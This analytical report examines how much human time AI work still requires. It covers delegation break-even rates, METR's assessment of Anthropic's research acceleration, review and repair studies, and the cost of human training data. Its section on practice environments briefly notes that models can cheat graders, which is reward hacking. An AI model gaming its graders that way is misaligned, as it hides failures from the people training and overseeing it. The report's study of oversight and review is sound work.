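Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that those two companies' internal data reveal little about the best agents. This probably explains part of the largest ratios, which compare each company's staff with the best model from any developer. When Naam uses each company's own models instead, the ratio drops from 133 to 33 for OpenAI and from 177 to 41 for Google. A lead for Anthropic can't explain the rest, because this comparison sets a company's models against their own performance in use. Naam couldn't make the same comparison for Anthropic,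 which he says hasn't published similarly detailed data.

The last criticism is that some delegated tasks are impossible for anyone to complete. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies in another team's system, or for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them, but they are common in real work. If they make up 20% of what researchers delegate, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80% success.

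If impossible tasks made up 10% of each band, excluding them would raise the 80% horizon in the rough calculation above from 16 minutes to 26. At 20% the horizon would be 44 minutes, and at 30% about 78. Even at 30%, the horizon lengthens only about fivefold, so impossible tasks alone are unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap.

Help from people may explain more. METR's agents work alone to the end, and a run that recovers from a bad start counts as a success. In OpenAI's data, a researcher may step in before the agent could recover, and the task then doesn't count as unaided. If successes with human help also counted, and agents succeeded on 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks as in the earlier estimate, the same curve would put the 80% horizon at about two and a half hours, nine times the unaided figure.

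Both numbers are rough, but the gap between them is directly relevant to whether human input predicts autonomy. If people mostly helped by giving the agent a hint or a missing password, a modest improvement in the models could lengthen the unaided horizon very quickly. If they mostly spent hours working with the agent, the unaided horizon should grow slowly. OpenAI could show which is the case by reporting how many minutes people spend on each successful task.

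### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about Anthropic concerns the overall pace of its research, not the success of individual tasks. METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

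METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

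Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

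Access to private data made one public estimate more precise. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

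The public benchmark data can be explained in other ways. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. The jump could come from training a bigger model, which doesn't require AI to help with research. Under this explanation, AI is still speeding up research, but by less.

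In a post on the same forum, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) argues that OpenAI's November data should count against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and similar gains should show up there. Researchers' token use and the amount of code they changed soared, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is a fair objection to treating usage as progress. It is weaker as evidence against faster progress, because experiments need computing power, which OpenAI names as another constraint, and researchers could learn more from the same number of experiments by choosing them better.

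It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's own progress to attribute to AI. On 24 November METR published an analysis of a recent acceleration in OpenAI's progress on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests this could have happened without AI systems doing any of the research, because OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once.

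Even if AI did cause the acceleration, the index would show it late. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that acceleration in capability scores is a lagging measure, because it appears only after a model has the gains. METR added that working out AI's share requires separate estimates of what human research and training compute contributed. A change in human input per task should be visible earlier, while the research is still going on.

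### From a doubled pace to researchers' time

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's conclusion how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". Suppose computing power and methods each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double total growth from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods already accounted for two thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of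 it.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, with equal weight on each:

research progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows as before, doubling research progress takes four times the labour and tripling it nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9. The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights, as the other rows of the table show.

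| Weight on labour | Labour speed-up if methods improve 2 times as fast | If they improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 27 |
| One half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need a growing speed-up just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold after several months at the higher pace, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues.

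The starting figure matters as much as the weights. If it is 1.4, the estimate from all developers' models, methods would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the labour speed-up would be about 3 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

A tenfold speed-up would correspond to 0.10 human minutes per human-equivalent minute, the measure used in the first section. That is near the low end of the range of 0.08 to 0.67 that METR found in its own staff's transcripts in January. But those transcripts cover only work people chose to do with an agent, while Cotra's figure has to cover everything a researcher does, including meetings, reading and deciding what to try next.

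The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic produced the figure itself, weighting tasks by human working time and relying partly on Claude's own ratings. If the weights reflect how long the work would take people, and the 26% took no human time at all, researchers would still have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast to make the work ten times as fast overall. Claude's share may have risen by October, but on the August figure most of a tenfold speed-up would have to come from tasks that people still led.

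## What it costs people to check and repair AI work

An agent can finish a day's work without human intervention and still leave someone with hours of review. Unaided success rates don't include that time. In the spreadsheet example, review and repair took 43 of the 71 minutes of human work.

Review is slow partly because the reviewer didn't do the work. A developer who writes code by hand learns along the way why each part is there, while a reviewer has to work it out from the result. The mistake may also lie far from where its effects appear. Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original error, which typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents mostly ignored it. To find that evidence, a reviewer has to read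 the whole record, not just the final result, and pick it out from everything else the agents did.

### When delegation saves time

Whether checking is worth the trouble depends on how long the task would take by hand. Let T be that time and p the chance that the agent's result is usable. The overhead c is the time a person spends on instructions, interventions and review, whatever the outcome. If a failed attempt is worthless, the person pays the overhead and then does the whole task by hand:

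expected human time = c + (1 − p) × T

Delegation saves time when this is less than T, which simplifies to:

p > c / T = (instructions + interventions + review) / T

For the spreadsheet task, the overhead is 10 + 12 + 25 = 47 minutes. The six minutes for the scaffold don't count, because the team has already built it. Dividing 47 by 240 gives a break-even success rate of about 20%. At a success rate of 50%, the expected human time is 167 minutes, a saving of 73 minutes.

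A 30-minute task with the same overhead would need a 157% success rate to break even, so delegating it would never save time. In practice, a small task needs a shorter brief and less review. With 12 minutes of overhead, a 30-minute task breaks even at a 40% success rate, which is still twice the rate for the longer task.

Delegating a long task can therefore be worthwhile even if the agent will usually fail. For a six-hour task with an hour of overhead, the break-even success rate is 17%, about half the 35% unaided success that OpenAI measured on tasks of four to eight hours. A rise in the length of delegated tasks therefore doesn't show that agents have become reliable at that length.

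Failed attempts are rarely worthless, though. If repairing one takes a fraction r of the time the whole task would take, the rule becomes:

p > 1 − (1 − c/T) / r

Setting r to 1 gives the original rule, which matches GDPval's assumption that the expert starts again. The table applies the general version to the 240-minute task with 47 minutes of overhead.

| Human work after a failure | r | Break-even success rate |
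|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.25 | None: delegation always saves time |
| 193 minutes | 0.80 | 0% |
| 216 minutes | 0.90 | 11% |
| 240 minutes | 1.00 | 20% |
| 300 minutes | 1.25 | 36% |

With 60-minute repairs, even an agent that always failed would take only 107 minutes of human time. The last row covers failures that leave the developer worse off than having no AI code, for instance when they spend an hour trying to save bad code before starting again. Quick repairs don't help with the 30-minute task that has 47 minutes of overhead, because the overhead alone is longer than the task.

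### Passing the tests is not being usable

The success rate in the rule has to count only work that people can use. Most coding benchmarks count any work that passes automated tests, which is an easier standard to meet.

In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none was fit to merge into the project as it stood. Each had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing tests, missing documentation or code that would be hard to maintain.

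METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each change fit to merge, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. It describes these estimates as very rough. If they are accurate, a success rate alone is not enough to judge whether delegation saves time. The agent's success rate was zero, but delegating a 78-minute task that needed a 42-minute repair would still have saved time if instructions and review together took less than 36 minutes.

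In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Even after an adjustment for inconsistency among reviewers, about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. When METR resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR treats 68% as a perfect score.

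Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Many needed more than a few finishing touches to be accepted. Even when METR counted a change as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. But a request for changes also requires human input, because someone has to write it and review the next version.

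Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this error in a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found it in only one of 27 issues.

METR's data also suggest that maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If so, benchmark trends exaggerate how fast the need for repair is falling. The evidence is weak, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when METR includes only models that were the best available when released.

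Both studies are now dated, as the newest model in either is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. In June 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark that assesses whether a maintainer would merge a code change. The work comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. A harder version followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

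Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can work out requirements that the user never stated. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent should fix both. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the task's blocking criteria. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% in October. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Because a blocked solution scores zero and no solution can score above 100%, at least about half of Fable 5.2's solutions met every blocking criterion, though the scores aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. That would have been impressive in 2025, when METR found nothing it could merge, although the tasks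 and standards differ.

Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Code, about twice its FrontierCode score. The difference partly reflects FrontierCode's harder tasks and partly reflects work that people do in ordinary use, when they state every requirement at the start or find what the agent missed afterwards. A more detailed brief may reduce the time people spend on repairs without reducing the total time they spend.

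The standard is also higher than the one human developers meet. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding subtle mistakes in the accepted code. Human work needs checking and repair too, so it is fairer to compare an agent's output with a skilled colleague's than with perfect code.

### METR's trials of total human time

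Researchers can measure total human time by adding up the time spent on instructions, review and repair, or by timing people working with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR that used the second method. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

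In one study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may therefore show a saving when AI actually slowed them down.

Screen recordings show that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. The ratio of human time to task size was about 1.19. Excluding waiting time, as the first section does, would lower it only to about 1.14.

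The trial counted the developer's time, including revisions after a colleague's review, but not the colleague's time. This omission probably matters little here, because the finished work was of similar quality in both conditions. In a company where AI users produce more code and leave others to check it, the same omission could hide much of the time spent checking and repairing AI work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results the following February.

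| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a time saving, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

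Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a time saving of around 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large one, compared with about 6% in METR's own data.

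The early trial is good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 increased total human time for these developers on code they knew well. The follow-up suggests that this time has since fallen, but doesn't establish by how much. Its saving of 4% to 18% is far smaller than METR's estimate from its staff's transcripts, but the follow-up also counts work that developers chose to do by hand when AI was allowed. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so the time a task would take by hand will become harder to measure.

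### How much review a given reliability requires

Researchers can measure review more directly by setting how reliable the final results must be and finding the least human checking that achieves it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *READY or Not* for 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. A typical question was whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which they could accept verdicts, sending the rest to a clinician.

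GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. If each review took ten minutes, using Sonnet 5 would save clinicians 16 hours per 1,000 cases.

The likely reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were wrong. To leave a margin of safety, the researchers chose thresholds that reached 81% on one half of the cases, then tested them on the other half. By a rough calculation, clinicians would have had to review about 48% of cases to reach 81% if the cases were chosen at random. Both systems needed fewer reviews than that, and Sonnet 5 needed far fewer. Human input can therefore fall when a model's stated confidence becomes a better guide to its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

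This is close to the measure a forecaster needs, because lower standards alone can't reduce the amount of review. But Chatrath and colleagues count cases, not minutes, and the cases a model is unsure about may take longer to check. No clinician reviewed the cases either; the study assumes that a clinician is right 90% of the time. If clinicians are right only 80% of the time, the average share of cases needing review rises by 23 percentage points. And at 76% reliability, nearly a quarter of the final verdicts would still be wrong, which few hospitals would accept.

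### Confident reviewers who miss defects

How often reviewers catch mistakes matters even more when nothing flags the mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the provided checks on two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect on the other two. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

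In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, but often in ways that couldn't have revealed the defect. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed it, but in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

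Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed.

A record of human minutes can mislead. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so it doesn't prove that looking longer finds more defects. But if everyone had missed every defect, the average would have fallen from about 7.8 minutes to 5.8, and the agent would have seemed to need a quarter less human input.

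Attention also faded quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. It fits the broader argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) that using automation weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. People tire of approving requests, come to trust a system that is usually right, and get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. If that is correct, review will get worse as agents improve, and the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch.

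Outside the laboratory, a lot of agent-written code gets no recorded review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written changes that established public projects merged in May and June 2026. In 44.3% of cases, nobody other than the author reviewed the change on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code. These figures leave out any review done before submission. A developer using Claude Code, for example, may read every line on their own computer first, so the differences between products may mostly reflect where people read the code.

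### Telling better work from less checking

Review time can fall because the work is better or because people have stopped looking. Checking less isn't always neglect, since review has a break-even rule of its own. It saves time if:

review time < chance of a defect × share of defects caught × extra cost of fixing one late

Suppose the shop's reviewer catches 80% of defects, and a defect takes 60 minutes to fix if someone finds it in review but 300 if customers find it first. When 30% of changes are defective, a 25-minute review saves an average of 58 minutes of repair time, so it is worthwhile. When 10% are defective, it saves only 19 minutes, less than the review takes, and the team would do better to shorten or skip it. A team that believes its agent has reached 10% when the true figure is still 30% might therefore cut reviews that still save time.

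People can distinguish better work from neglect by counting the defects found later for each hour spent on review. The table compares two ways the shop might halve its review time, using invented figures for 100 tasks.

| | Starting point | Better agent | Less careful checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review per task | 25 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Defective changes | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Defects caught in review | 24 | 8 | 12 |
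| Defects found later | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Later defects per hour of review | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Review and immediate repair per task | 39 minutes | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The same, plus later repairs | 57 minutes | 23 minutes | 74 minutes |

If the team stops logging when it accepts the work, recorded human input falls by about half, whether the cause is a better agent or less careful checking. If the log includes later repairs, human input falls by about 60% with the better agent but rises by more than a quarter with less careful checking. The number of later defects per hour of review falls slightly with the better agent and rises sixfold with less careful checking.

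Defects take time to surface, so a company should count them over the same period, such as three months, after each batch of work. It should also report later defects per task, because later defects per hour of review can rise even as the work improves if review time falls faster than the number of defects.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites figures from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than individual productivity. People apparently spent more time checking and still missed more problems, perhaps because there was much more code to check. Faros AI is a vendor, and its data don't show how many of the bugs came from AI-written code.

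Waiting for defects to surface is slow, and some never do. Counting the defects reviewers catch isn't enough either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one check per result generally can't establish how accurate the work is. A company could have experts re-examine a random sample of the work it has already accepted. It could also plant known defects in work awaiting review, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many its staff find. Planting defects would give an answer within days, but it would probably overstate how many defects staff normally catch, since some participants in that study checked more carefully once they suspected a trap.

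## How much human labour goes into training

People check models' work during training, where a single judgment can influence every task the model does afterwards, while reviewing an agent's finished work affects only one task. The first section's sum includes a share of this training labour, but the spreadsheet example left it out.

Developers are spending more on this work, but the labour behind each task can fall even as total spending rises. Higher spending is therefore compatible with AI systems needing less and less from people.

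### How a person's ranking trains a model

InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model and forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. About 40 contractors helped turn GPT-3, which merely continued a text, into a model that followed instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, in a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and then ranked the model's own answers.

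For each ranking, a contractor read a user's request, such as one to summarise a news article, and between four and nine answers. The contractor scored each answer from 1 to 7 and noted faults, such as ignoring the instruction or giving harmful advice, then ranked all the answers from best to worst.

Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so rankings for 33,000 prompts gave OpenAI somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. From these, a second model, called the reward model, learned to give each answer a score, or reward, that fits this formula:

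chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If A's reward is 1.5 and B's is 0.4, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 75%. Training widens the gap a little if the labeller preferred A, and narrows it by about three times as much if the labeller preferred B, because the prediction was further off.

Training then continued on 31,000 other prompts without any human labelling. The reward model scored InstructGPT's answers, and training adjusted InstructGPT to earn higher scores. The reward model could stand in for people because it correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences of labellers it hadn't learned from, nearly matching the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

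The effort was small by later standards. The data, including what OpenAI set aside for validation, consisted of contractors' rankings of answers to about 51,000 prompts and about 14,000 demonstrations. If each ranking took 15 minutes and each demonstration 10, the work took about 15,000 hours, or nine to ten weeks of full-time work for 40 people. Even so, labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

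### Replacing the labellers

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic replaced all human labels for harms with a model's judgments. People wrote a short list of principles for the model to apply. The training still relied on human preferences about helpfulness. The method also saves labour when a developer wants to change how the model behaves, because someone can edit the list instead of collecting new labels.

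Judgments by models are also much cheaper. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* quotes $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. At that price, a 1,000-token judgment costs 1.5 cents. A person paid $30 an hour who takes five minutes costs $2.50, about 170 times as much. The saving is only worthwhile if the model judges about as well as the person. A model that can't tell good legal advice from bad would pass its mistakes on to the model it trains.

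In mathematics and programming, a program can grade a model's work by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. According to an article for Epoch AI by Barber and Denain, OpenAI began the current wave of this kind of training when it trained its o1 model on such problems. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made the approach widely known. Its developers prepared a few thousand examples for initial training, then rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems over many attempts. People still had to supply problems with known answers, but they didn't have to grade the model's solutions.

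No program can test whether an advertisement is persuasive or a financial analysis is sound, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. One of them, Katya (a pseudonym), lost her work in content marketing to AI and then took a job with Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data. She appears in 凤凰网's 2026 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them").

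Several hundred people on Katya's project made up requests that a chatbot might receive. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Writing a rubric takes far longer than ranking a few answers, but a model can then use the rubric to grade any number of attempts, while a ranking covers only the answers the person has seen.

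### Practice environments

A rubric or automatic test is often part of a reinforcement learning environment, in which a model learns by trial and error. The environment determines what the model can do, such as clicking buttons or running code, and what happens as a result. Each task has a prompt and a grader. For example, in a copy of Excel, the prompt might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The model tries the task many times, and training reinforces the strategies that worked.

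Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies around the start of 2026. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with complex software tasks occasionally costing $20,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as shared use.

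These prices are high for a single task, but each task supports many attempts. If a model tries a $1,000 task 128 times, the task costs about $8 per graded attempt, and less if the developer reuses it for the next model.

Tasks become less useful for training as models improve. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, training has no basis for favouring one strategy over another. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start, and one suggested that a developer might drop a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. People then have to write harder tasks and make sure models can't cheat the graders. According to one founder, checking for cheating takes "many many iterations".

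Mechanize, which sells environments, argues that developers should pay more for each task because a poor one wastes the computing power spent training on it. It expects that computing cost to reach a few thousand dollars per task. Other estimates, for a hard software task, are lower, from $10 to $1,000. If Mechanize is right, the human labour in each task should keep growing as tasks get longer.

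### Whether spending, pay and hours are rising

Developers' published accounts show little about what they spend on human data. Epoch AI has broken down costs at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing, staff and other spending, with no separate category for human data. The revenue of the companies that supply the data is a better guide to this spending.

Scale AI, for years the best-known supplier, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that its competitor Surge AI was earning $1.2 billion a year by then. Newer companies have since grown quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake's AI training business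 is bringing in nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million.

The most detailed figures are for Mercor and come from a financial document obtained by the news site The Information. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

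Estimates of the whole market are rougher. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* puts annual spending on outside suppliers at roughly $7 billion. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* gives $9.3 billion for 2026 and forecasts 18% annual growth. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, cites rough estimates above $10 billion but notes the lack of good statistics. Mercor has grown much faster than 18%, so some of its growth probably came from taking business from competitors. SemiAnalysis describes other suppliers moving in to fill a large gap left by Scale AI.

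Some evidence points the other way. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast in which OpenAI's spending on training data falls from $500 million a year to $200 million. But training data can include licensed text as well as human labour, and the fall is only forecast. Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that customers have sometimes cut back and that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets one year.

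Plans are also easy to mistake for spending. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Some of the difference could be in-house work, which doesn't appear in suppliers' revenue. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing "substantially more" of the work themselves.

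The evidence suggests that total spending on human labour is rising, although more slowly than the fastest-growing suppliers' revenue. It remains small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. ddkang argues that human data costs more than the computing for training, but that comparison leaves out the experiments and failed runs that a research budget also covers.

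Suppliers' revenue doesn't directly measure labour either. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. At that margin, contractors' share would fall to 44%, so Mercor's revenue could grow by half without its contractors earning more in total.

Hourly pay is hard to track because it varies so much. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that the median rates advertised by different platforms for US residents working in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour on 4 December 2026. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. The average has probably risen because experts have replaced general labellers, so a higher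 average doesn't show that the same lawyer earns more than a year ago.

Hours can be estimated from pay. Two thirds of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $410 million, which would buy 4.1 million hours of work at an average of $100 an hour, or 8.2 million at $50. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so each would work five to ten hours a week, which is plausible for part-time work.

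The lower figure implies that about 3.7 million of those hours went to foundation model developers. If the developers had divided these hours equally among 25 models, each model would have received about 150,000 hours, ten times the estimate for InstructGPT. The hours cover six months of work from one supplier, though some went into testing models rather than training them. Human hours per model have therefore almost certainly risen since 2022. It is less clear whether they have risen since 2024, because Mercor gained business as other suppliers lost it, and higher pay could account for some of the extra spending.

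### Cost per label, labour per model and labour per task

People often confuse three quantities. The cost per label is what a developer pays for one human judgment, rubric or practice task. Human labour per model is all the human time that goes into training one model. Human labour per task served is that time divided by the number of tasks the model does for its users. This last figure belongs in the first section's sum.

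The example below uses invented figures. It counts a rubric or practice task as one label and assumes that each year's data goes into a single model.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $50 | $100 |
| Time per label | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Cost per label | $25 | $200 |
| Number of labels | 40 million | 15 million |
| Human labour per model | 20 million hours | 30 million hours |
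| Total spending | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Tasks served | 10 billion | 60 billion |
| Spending per task served | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Human labour per task served | 7.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

In the second year, each label costs eight times as much and the model takes 50% more human labour to train. But the labour per task falls by three quarters because people use the model much more. As with a reused scaffold, the fall doesn't mean the model needs less human work.

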